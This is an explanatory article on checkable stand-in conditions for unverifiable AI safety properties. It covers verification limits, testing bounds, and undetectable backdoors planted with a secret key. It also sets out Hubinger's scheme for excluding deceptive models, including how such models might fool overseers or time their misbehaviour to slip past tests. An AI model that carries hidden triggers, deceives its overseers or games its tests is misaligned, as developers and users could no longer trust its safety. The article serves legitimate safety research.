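# Checkable conditions used in place of safety properties that cannot be verified

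## Checking one property in place of another

In AI safety, a stand-in condition is a property of an AI system that developers or regulators check because they cannot check the property they care about, called the target property. The target property is usually a claim about everything that might happen to the system, such as that no attacker can make a model cause a catastrophe, or that a model will never deceive the people who run it. Nobody can try every attack, and there are mathematical limits on what anyone can decide directly about such claims, even for ordinary programs. So people check narrower properties. They prove that an image classifier gives the same answer for all pictures close to a given picture, measure how well a language model finds security flaws, or test whether it fails at tasks an attacker would need done.

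S stands for the target property, A for the stand-in condition, and O for the verdict of the check, the procedure that decides whether A holds. The check passes a system when it reports that A holds, and fails it otherwise. O can be wrong about A, because A is a fact about the system and O is what a tool or team concluded about that fact. The notation comes from research on models that might deceive their trainers, where A and O must meet conditions beyond those below.

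### From a passed check to a safe system

A pass establishes that the system in use is safe if all of these links hold:

1. A implies S: every system that meets the stand-in condition has the target property.
2. O implies A: every system that passes the check meets the stand-in condition.
3. The system checked is the system used.

The inference fails if any one of its steps fails. Even a very precise test of an ability is worthless if that ability has little to do with the harm. Similarly, a theorem that A implies S doesn't help if nobody can tell whether A holds.

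The system checked must be the system used, but developers keep changing a model between test and release, and they surround it with filters and tools. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), outside evaluators tested the model's refusals on an early snapshot, while the company's own results come from the final version unless it notes otherwise. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 System Card* describes one model released in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted, so a check that relies on Fable's safeguards does not carry over to it.

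A proof about a neural network may not hold for the deployed version, even if the two have identical parameters. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers prove properties of a network computed with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In double-precision arithmetic that rounds down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, because the computer loses the 1 at the first step, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. The researchers built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in a particular deployment environment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this attack.

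### Sufficient and necessary, sound and complete

A condition A is sufficient for a target property S if A implies S, though S may also hold without A. A is necessary for S if S cannot hold without it. *A Complementary Approach to Incorrectness Typing* (Li, Pull and Ramsay, 2025) gives the example of a function that computes x to the power y by repeated multiplication. For the result to be an integer, y must be an integer, so that condition is necessary. It is not sufficient, because the function fails if y = 2 and x is a value that cannot be multiplied. Requiring x to be an integer is not necessary, because when y = 0 the function returns 1 without using x.

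A check is sound if it never passes a system that lacks the property it is meant to establish, and complete if it never fails a system that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a check that fails everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. Szász and colleagues note a more realistic case, the ordinary search for adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. If the search reports a pass whenever it finds no such input, it is complete, because it cannot find an input that doesn't exist, but it is not sound, because it may miss one that does. The same is true of red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

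*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) contrasts exact methods, which determine whether a classifier's answer can change within a given distance of an input, with conservative methods, which either certify that it cannot or decline to certify. A conservative method may decline even when the answer is stable. The exact methods available at the time did not scale beyond moderate-sized networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exact problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Research has concentrated on conservative methods.

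A check that is sound for property A can be unsound for property S if A does not imply S.

### When the verdict and the truth disagree

Setting the verdict against the target property gives four combinations:

| | S holds (safe) | S does not hold (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Check passes | Correct pass | False assurance |
| Check fails | False alarm | Correct fail |

A check that is sound for S gives no false assurances, and one that is complete for S gives no false alarms. The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" can be confusing here because their meaning depends on which result counts as positive. *Ill-Typed Programs Don't Evaluate* (Ramsay and Walpole, 2023) uses "false positive" for a good program that a tool rejects, which makes sense if the tool is looking for bugs. If the positive result is a safety certificate, a false positive is an unsafe program that the tool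 accepts.

A false alarm can occur because A is stricter than S, so that a safe system does not meet it, or because the system meets A but the check fails to confirm this, as when a conservative method does not certify a stable answer. The "correct pass" cell of the table also includes cases where the check wrongly reports that A holds but the system happens to be safe anyway.

### An example from programming

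A type checker is a tool, usually part of a compiler, that reads a program before it runs and looks for operations on the wrong kind of data, such as subtracting one from a list. Pierce, in *Types and Programming Languages*, describes type systems as methods for proving the absence of certain bad behaviours, and illustrates the price with a program of this form:

```
if <complex test> then 5 else <type error>
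```

When the program runs, the result is 5 if the test is true, and the computer runs the faulty branch if the test is false. Suppose the test is always true. The faulty branch never runs, so S, "this program never commits a type error when it runs", holds. But the checker does not run the test. It computes a type for each expression from the types of its parts, finds none for the faulty branch, and rejects the program. Here A is "every part of the program has a type under the rules". The checker is right that A is false, and the false alarm arises only because A can be false when S is true.

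Ramsay and Walpole give an even simpler example, `if true then 1 else (1, 1)`. The first branch will obviously run, and neither branch contains an error. Many type systems still reject the expression because one branch yields a number and the other a pair.

Programmers put up with this because passing the check can guarantee that a program is free of certain errors. The textbook chapter *Safety and Soundness* explains that a checker that assigns an expression the type Number is in effect predicting that the expression will produce a number when it runs. A soundness theorem proves that such predictions hold, but it covers only the errors that the type system was designed to exclude. Pierce notes that most type systems can ensure that arithmetic operations receive numbers, but not that a program never divides by zero. Mainstream checkers for functional languages likewise accept a program that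 takes the first element of an empty list, which then fails when it runs. Whether that counts as false assurance depends on how S was worded. For AI systems, much of that wording is in the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker or a misbehaving model can do.

### What follows from a failed check

If a checkable condition A is sufficient for a safety property S, a system that fails A may or may not have S. Similarly, everyone who lives in Paris lives in France, but someone who doesn't live in Paris may live elsewhere in France or in another country. Li and colleagues note that a program that a type system cannot type may contain an error, or may be beyond what the type system can analyze. The failed check rules out only one possible proof of safety. It can still be evidence of danger if unsafe systems fail the check more often than safe ones, but that depends on the check's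 error rates, which cannot be derived from the fact that A implies S.

Concluding that a program is faulty because it fails a check requires a second theorem, beyond the one showing that programs that pass are safe. Ramsay and Walpole built a type system that has both. The usual kind of type system lets one prove that an expression has a type. Theirs also lets one refute it, and they reserve the term "ill-typed" for programs refuted in this way, such as one that subtracts one twice from a pair of values. They prove that well-typed programs do not go wrong, and separately that ill-typed programs either run forever or get stuck, so they never produce a result. Failing to find a type for a program does not make it ill-typed in this sense, since it may just be unproven. Li and colleagues developed the approach further and used it to certify that several textbook programs, written in the style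 of the language Erlang, do go wrong. The work needed new rules and new proofs because the second theorem does not follow from the first.

### Stand-in conditions for AI systems

A certified radius, a term used mainly in the study of classifiers, is a distance around an input within which the classifier's answer provably does not change. Cohen and colleagues obtain one by adding random noise to many copies of the input and taking the classifier's most frequent answer. The larger that answer's lead over the others, the larger the radius.

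A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. The condition checked in place of safety is that the model stays below that level, so the better a model scores on a test of dangerous skills, the closer it is to failing the check.

Arguments from tests try to show that a model cannot do what it would need to do to cause harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form. A red team lists ways of causing a catastrophe, designs easier "proxy tasks" that anyone attempting them would have to be able to do, and shows that the model fails at these tasks even after being trained on them. Such arguments overlap with thresholds, since developers often place a model below a threshold because it failed a set of tasks.

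The links have very different support in each case.

| | A implies S | O implies A | System checked is system used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radii | Argued: attackers make only small changes, and the original answer was right | Proved, apart from a small chance of sampling error that the tester sets in advance | Usually assumed; can fail through rounding |
| Capability thresholds | Argued from a threat model | Measured, with judgement about whether the tests brought out the model's full ability | Partly documented; depends on version, tools and safeguards |
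| Arguments from tests | Argued: the proxy tasks cover what real attackers would try | Measured, plus an argument that training brings out hidden ability | Argued: the model stays incapable while in use |

Only one entry in the table is a proof, and it concerns the stability of an answer. Brau and colleagues point out that if a classifier is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The weak spot in arguments from tests is usually the coverage of the proxy tasks. Clymer and colleagues expect it to be hard to show that a red team has been as ingenious as later users, who may, for example, build better supporting software around the model.

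### Thresholds that people read in both directions

People often treat a capability threshold as the border between safety and danger. This combines the claim that models below the threshold are safe, which makes low ability sufficient for safety, with the claim that models above it are dangerous, which makes low ability necessary. Neither claim follows from the other, and they need different evidence. The first needs reasons to think that the model cannot do something, while the second needs a demonstration that it can, plus an account of how harm would result.

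OpenAI kept the evidence separate when it handled its model Astra in 2026. Critical is the top level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* places the GPT-5.6 models, a generation earlier than Astra, below Critical because they could not carry out attacks from start to finish on hardened targets in testing. Two of them could find flaws and pieces of attacks, so the rating doesn't establish what a skilled person could do with their help.

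On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced only that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI no longer claimed that the model was below the threshold, but it did not yet claim that the model was above it. It made that stronger claim on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), after gathering more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen that material in training, the company also tested it on 20 flaws disclosed more recently, where it did far better than its predecessor. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and, on a hardened operating system, went from an ordinary account to full control.

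OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra meets the Critical threshold and that the company had strengthened its protections accordingly. Crossing the threshold showed what the model could do, but the safety of releasing it also depended on the safeguards, which OpenAI had to argue for separately.

Sometimes there is no good evidence either that a risk is low or that it is high. Anthropic (2026), explaining a revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models do well on most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results are not strong evidence that the risk is high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were ambiguous too. The check is also not always fixed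 beforehand. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Developers have responded to this uncertainty by adding safeguards anyway. According to its *GPT-5* safety documentation, OpenAI treated the model's reasoning version as High, the level below Critical, for biological and chemical risk, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic took similar precautions when its models approached a threshold, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

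## Why the safety property itself cannot be checked

Several results in computer science and statistics show limits on how far people can check a target property directly. Some concern what a program can work out by examining a model, and others what testers can learn from the model's answers. The most famous, Rice's theorem, does not strictly apply to the AI systems in use.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide which programs have a given property if that property meets two conditions. It must concern what programs do rather than how their code is written, and it must be non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others don't. The property "never performs a forbidden action" meets both conditions.

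The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing had shown that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program ever performs the forbidden action. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, one could write a new program that first runs M on w in isolation and then performs the forbidden action. The new program is safe exactly if M never stops on w, so the checker would solve the halting problem, and therefore it cannot exist. The same argument works for other properties. If a program that runs forever without doing anything has the property, one replaces the forbidden action with the behaviour of a program that lacks it. If it lacks the property, one uses the behaviour of a program that has it.

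Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this to a gatekeeper that decides which programs written by an AI assistant may run. Running an unsafe program eventually reveals the forbidden action, so every unsafe program can be confirmed as unsafe, but no method confirms every safe program as safe. For example, a program could search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody had proved the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote. A longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem, because for any sound rulebook of n bits (one that certifies only safe programs), Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about n bits that the rulebook does not certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the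 forbidden action if it finds one. Because the rulebook is sound, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and never performs the action.

Rice's theorem only rules out a safety check that works for every program, so people can still prove that particular programs are safe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to arbitrary AI models and concludes that developers should build alignment into the architecture instead of trying to establish it afterwards.

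Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A deterministic program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it has not misbehaved after 2ᵐ steps, it never will, because it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same steps from there. But running a program for that long is impractical even with 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 letters, because 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about whether programs misbehave within 2ᵐ steps needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps itself for some program whose length is only proportional to m. Such programs are built to defeat the checker. Hard cases were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs.

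Language models are finite in this sense, because they compute with limited precision and read inputs of limited length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether any text makes a given transformer encoder return a certain output. Such an encoder is a relative of today's language models that reads a text and returns a score. The question is undecidable for an idealised encoder, but becomes decidable if the length of the text or the precision of the arithmetic is limited. Even a decidable question can be impractical to answer, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the pieces of text it processes, has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, too many to check one by one.

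### The cost of verifying a finite network

For finite networks, the obstacle is computing time. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and returns the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The verification problem is to decide whether any input in a given range leads to an output in a given range, with both ranges defined by linear inequalities. If the output range consists of the bad outputs, the network is safe exactly when no such input exists.

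Katz and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but decades of effort have produced no fast method for finding one. A fast method for any one of these problems would yield fast methods for thousands of others. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause. Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU suffices to compute

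1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and its output is n exactly if the inputs solve the puzzle. Extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the network can output n could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original proof and repaired them. They also showed that the problem remains just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so simplifying the architecture offers little relief. What does help is limiting the number of ReLUs.

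Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases. Within each case the network is linear and easy to analyse. The Reluplex algorithm is designed to split the problem into cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues used it to prove several properties of prototype networks for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft, including that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so a naive method could have had to check 2³⁰⁰ cases. NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all networks, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

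The known hardness results are stronger for transformers. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that basic verification problems for fixed-precision transformers are EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, solving them takes memory that grows exponentially with the size of the model, whether or not P equals NP.

All this assumes that somebody has written the property in mathematical form. Inequalities can express "clear of conflict if the other aircraft is far away", but nobody knows how to express "no attacker can make this model cause a catastrophe" that way, because whether an answer contributes to a catastrophe depends on what people do with it.

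The results limit what can be checked, but they don't make safe systems impossible, because a system can be safe even if nobody can prove it. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) nevertheless includes the hardness of verification among five arguments that perfect safety through machine learning is impossible.

### How much testing can establish

Testers can avoid these computations by running the model and counting failures. Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and testers draw n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the 95% confidence level, set this chance to 5%:

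(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%.

Testers need about three million trials with no failures to bring the bound on the failure rate down to one in a million. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day, which is tolerable if the failures are spelling mistakes but not if they are working instructions for a weapon.

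The bound also assumes that testers recognise every failure and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that can tell the two apart may behave differently. Most importantly, the bound assumes that test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in use. An attacker breaks this assumption by seeking out inputs that cause failures.

Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains one particular string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so testers who try three million at random have about a 1 in 10²² chance of finding it. They will almost certainly see no failures and use the rule of three to report a failure rate below one in a million, which is correct for random strings. An attacker who knows the string still succeeds every time. More random trials would lower the bound without making the attacker's task any harder, because the rule of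 three bounds the average failure rate over inputs, while "no attacker can make this model cause a catastrophe" is a claim about the worst input.

Real attackers usually have to search for such an input, and testers can search too. A long, skilled search that finds nothing is some evidence that later attackers will also struggle to find one. But no formula like 3/n gives the strength of that evidence, which depends on how the testers' skill, time and tools compare with the attackers'.

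### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, in some cases no practical search can find a model's dangerous inputs, even with access to its parameters. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on sample applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

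If one-way functions exist, such a backdoor is possible in any classifier that the bank can test only by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography already depends on their existence. No efficient tester without the key can then find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ.

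The other main result applies when the bank can inspect everything, including the parameters and the training data. For certain training methods, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. For one of these methods, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. The dishonest company can use the prescribed training procedure and data, since it only needs to tamper with the random numbers.

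These backdoors undermine any efficient check for robustness, the property that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Suppose a training method of this kind produced perfectly robust classifiers. A dishonest trainer could produce classifiers that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust ones, but in which a small change to any input can change the answer. An efficient check must pass both kinds about as often, because otherwise its verdicts would distinguish them. So it must either pass backdoored classifiers or reject robust ones.

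However, the result for fully visible classifiers covers only networks with one hidden layer, where the first-layer parameters are random and fixed and only the output layer is trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the further training that most networks undergo. They have not shown that this method can hide a backdoor in a large language model.

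*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers with less control cannot achieve the same secrecy. If the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor enters the model only through the labels of doctored training examples, the training procedure must learn the rule from those examples. A defender who has the model's parameters and equally many labelled examples can rerun the procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and someone who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have any. Kaneko notes that the results concern reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor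 exists.

A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to the input and averages the classifier's answers, much as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter do in their certificates. This works only if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise, and a trainer who knows the amount of noise in advance can design the backdoor to need larger changes.

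### Agarwal's trilemma

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) combines several of these limits into the claim that no check of alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A check is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. According to her first theorem, a sound and complete check cannot be tractable, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard and Rice's theorem applies to more powerful architectures. She acknowledges that deployed language models are finite, so the NP-hardness result applies to them and Rice's theorem does not. According to her second theorem, a sound and tractable check cannot be complete, because it has time to try only finitely many inputs.

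Agarwal illustrates both with a simple classifier that has a single parameter θ. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. She calls it aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the inputs, which is the case exactly when θ is at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they give different answers only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. If all the test inputs lie outside that interval, the two give the same outputs in testing, so a sound check must reject both, including the aligned one.

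The proof of the second theorem assumes that a check's verdict depends only on the system's answers to test inputs, but Agarwal defines a check as a procedure that receives the system itself. A check that receives the system can be sound, complete and very fast, because it can read the parameter and compare it with 0.05. It passes the classifier with 0.04 and fails the one with 0.06.

Even a check that can only submit inputs does much better than the example suggests, because it can choose them. An input of 0.05 yields 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so that one test correctly classifies every system except the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal also derives that a check with n test inputs must reject a range of aligned classifiers of size at least 1/(2(n + 1)), but her derivation sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the test inputs are chosen. A tester who knows what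 counts as aligned can choose the inputs with that boundary in mind.

She also argues that the two barriers are independent, so the second would remain even if P equalled NP. This is wrong for a check that reads the parameters. If P equalled NP, such a check could quickly decide whether a ReLU network ever breaks a given linear constraint, without trying any inputs.

Agarwal adds an experiment with a small network that takes two numbers as input and has 32 ReLUs. She trained it to output at least 0.5 throughout a square, then applied a fast, sound method that computes a guaranteed lower bound on the output. The method certified a region covering 49% of the square but was inconclusive for the next larger region, at 64%. She attributes the gap to her second theorem, but it is a weakness of the fast method on this network, and no theorem makes it unavoidable. The 32 ReLUs are in one layer, so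 they divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each. An exact method could examine all the pieces in moments and determine whether the network has the property.

The trilemma holds without the second theorem. If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness implies that no check that reads the parameters of ReLU networks can be sound, complete and tractable. But Agarwal states the trilemma too broadly, for every non-trivial property of a network's behaviour. Whether a network outputs 1 on one particular input is such a property, and anyone can check it by running the network once. The difficulty arises for properties that must hold over a range of inputs, which include most safety properties.

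Part of the statistical argument also still applies to testers who can only use a model through its interface. A well-placed test of the simple classifier reveals a lot because the classifier can change its answer at only one point. But a large model could contain a secret trigger anywhere, and its answers to one set of inputs need not constrain its answers to others. In that case, no finite number of tests can prove that the model is safe on all inputs, however much computing power the tester has.

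### Giving up completeness

No check can be sound, complete and tractable for every network, so its designers must give up one of the three. Giving up tractability is reasonable for small networks, as the work on aircraft shows. Ordinary testing gives up soundness, so it is practical at any size but can pass an unsafe system. Designers who want a guarantee for a large system must give up completeness and accept some false alarms.

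The remaining option is a sufficient condition for the target property S. Any sound check for S provides one, because passing the check implies S. Designers usually start instead with a property A that is easy to establish and prove that it implies S, as the designers of type systems do. The hardness results do not prevent this, because A can leave out some safe systems. Pérez-Acle reaches a similar conclusion about the gatekeeper, which needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, rather than a verdict on every program.

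The number of false alarms depends on which systems people submit. A condition that few existing networks meet can still be useful if developers can train new ones to meet it, just as programmers learn to write code that the type checker accepts. Certified radii for image classifiers come from sound but incomplete checks of this kind.

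## Conditions meant to exclude deceptive models

A deceptive model behaves well during training and testing so that it can pursue other goals later. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of safety, and developers may not know what deception looks like in a model's parameters. Two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, proposed looking instead for a simpler condition that no deceptive model meets. Developers would check for it throughout training to prevent a deceptive model from ever arising.

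### Relaxed adversarial training

Ordinary training improves a model's average performance, but the model can still fail disastrously in rare cases. In February 2018, Christiano argued that developers also need guarantees about the worst case, at least for "malign" failures, in which a system stays competent but works towards the wrong goal. He thought that preventing every "benign" failure, in which a system merely performs badly in an unfamiliar situation, was neither necessary nor possible.

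Christiano aims for "acceptable" behaviour, which is a lower standard than good behaviour. He wants to define it so that a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average is good enough, and so that requiring acceptability does not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting.

One way to pursue this is adversarial training. An adversary, usually another model, searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and training penalises the model for what the adversary finds. Christiano illustrates the weakness with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody could factor when he wrote. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the two factors. Even an adversary that understands the model perfectly cannot produce such an input, but the model could receive one later if somebody publishes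 the factors.

The adversary can easily describe the input, however, as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to supply a pseudo-input, and an overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit it. The descriptions must be limited somehow. If the adversary could submit "inputs that make the model want to kill everyone", even a safe model would fail, because the description already includes the bad behaviour.

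Hubinger replaced this limit with probabilities in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). For a description α, the model's penalty is

P(an input in use fits α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits α),

with both probabilities estimated by the overseer. If the overseer gives the factors a 10% chance of turning up and thinks the model would then misbehave with 90% probability, the penalty is 0.09. Far-fetched descriptions earn small penalties. If the estimates are right, the penalty never exceeds the model's total probability of misbehaving, because it counts only the inputs that fit α.

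The overseer in this scheme is an "amplified" version of the model, for instance a person who answers questions with the model's help. The overseer starts out uncertain, so with a bad model it only has to remain unconvinced that the model is safe, not prove that it is bad. Hubinger thinks it is harder to ensure that some competitive model can convince the overseer. This requires tools for understanding a network's internals, because nobody can test the model on inputs they don't have. It also requires deciding what the overseer should look for.

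### Hubinger's six requirements

Hubinger took up that question in a research agenda from around 2020. He calls the stand-in condition an "acceptability predicate". In the notation introduced earlier, S means that a model is not catastrophic, A means that it meets the condition, and O means that the overseer thinks it meets the condition. Deceptive models count as catastrophic.

The *basic acceptability* requirement is that A implies S. The *basic oversight* requirement is that if S holds and the overseer passes the model, A holds too. This is weaker than requiring O to imply A for every model. Hubinger does not want to rely on an overseer that no deceptive model can fool, so he assumes nothing about its verdicts on catastrophic models. Together, the two requirements rule out three of the eight possible combinations and leave five:

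| Model | Condition A | Overseer | Hubinger's name | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Met | Passes it | Effective | Effective |
| Safe | Met | Fails it | Overseer-disallowed | Buffer |
| Safe | Not met | Fails it | Acceptability-disallowed | Buffer |
| Catastrophic | Not met | Fails it | Detectable catastrophic | Danger |
| Catastrophic | Not met | Passes it | Undetectable catastrophic | Danger |

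The last row is a false assurance, so a pass does not establish safety by itself. The guarantee has to come from the route that training takes, which two more requirements constrain. The *buffer* requirement is that training cannot go from an effective model to the danger zone in a single step, so it must enter the buffer zone first. The *oversight gradient* requirement is that the gradient in the buffer zone, the direction in which training adjusts the model, leads back to the effective models and away from danger. Training must also start outside the danger zone, but Hubinger leaves this off his list because it does not depend on the choice of A.

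The guarantee then follows step by step. Suppose the current model is safe. If the overseer passes it, basic oversight implies that it meets A, so it is an effective model, and the buffer requirement keeps the next model out of the danger zone. If the overseer fails it, the model is in the buffer zone, and the oversight gradient requirement keeps the next model out of the danger zone. Either way the next model is safe, and the argument repeats until training ends. The argument never uses a verdict on a catastrophic model.

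The last two requirements concern competitiveness. *Performance competitiveness* means that the best effective model is not much worse than the best safe model of any kind. Hubinger does not require it to match the best deceptive model, which may perform better. *Training competitiveness* means that adding the overseer's verdict to the training objective does not make training much harder, so the condition must be fairly easy to verify.

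Hubinger acknowledges that real training would meet the requirements only approximately. Training usually estimates the gradient from a random sample of data, so the estimate cannot always point in the right direction, and he hopes only for something close to "always". But if each step had even a one-in-a-million independent chance of entering the danger zone, the chance of entering it at least once in a million steps would be about 63%. The buffer requirement is also hard to guarantee because a small change to a model's parameters can greatly change how it works.

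### How training can reach the danger zone

In the simplest failure Hubinger describes, an effective model becomes undetectably catastrophic in one step, without warning, because the overseer approves every model along the way. This can happen even if the buffer seemed reliable earlier. When a weak model starts to deceive, it does so badly and the overseer notices. If the model starts once it is more competent, it may hide its deception well from the start.

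On another path, the model first becomes detectably catastrophic, and the overseer objects. Further training pushes the model towards whatever raises the overseer's estimate of its acceptability, and for a model that deceives badly, the easiest improvement may be to deceive better. When the overseer stops objecting, it looks to the developers as if they have found and fixed the problem. Hubinger therefore includes detectable catastrophic models in the danger zone. He warns against the view that it is reasonable to detect and correct deception itself but not violations of a condition that merely excludes it.

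Training can also pass through the buffer zone, as it should, and still end up in the danger zone because the gradient there points the wrong way. Finally, training can start in the danger zone. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely for a randomly initialised network, because a deceptive model needs to understand its own training process. It is a more serious possibility when developers first train a model to predict text and only then try to make it safe, as they usually do when building a chatbot.

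Hubinger has claimed that anyone who has to judge whether an arbitrary finished model is deceptive has already lost. A critic replied that this is probably false unless the model is much smarter than the overseer, because an overseer trained specifically to detect deception could become very good at it.

Tests also provide some evidence if the model cannot tell them from real use. In his 2019 post, Hubinger considers a deceptive model that cannot tell them apart and misbehaves at random to have a chance of doing so in real use. Suppose there are n steps of training and m steps of use, and the model succeeds only if it behaves well throughout training and misbehaves at least once in use. If it behaves well with probability p at each step, it succeeds with probability pⁿ(1 − pᵐ). This is highest when pᵐ = n/(n + m), so a model that gets through training misbehaves in use with probability m/(n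 + m). That probability is 1 in 11 if training has ten times as many steps as use, and 10 in 11 if use has ten times as many steps as training.

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a paper in economic theory, supports the more hopeful reading. In its model, the people in charge can use tests to screen out a misaligned AI with imperfect recall or to discipline its behaviour in deployment, and with enough tests they can do so arbitrarily well. Screening still works if the AI has partial information about whether a task is a test. Test results for a deceptive model can therefore be informative, but only if the model remains unsure when it is being tested. Hubinger's argument is designed not to depend on that uncertainty.

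### The price of a wide buffer

The buffer zone is the set of safe models that fail the check. Widening it makes an unsafe model less likely to pass, but it also rejects more safe models, which reduces performance competitiveness.

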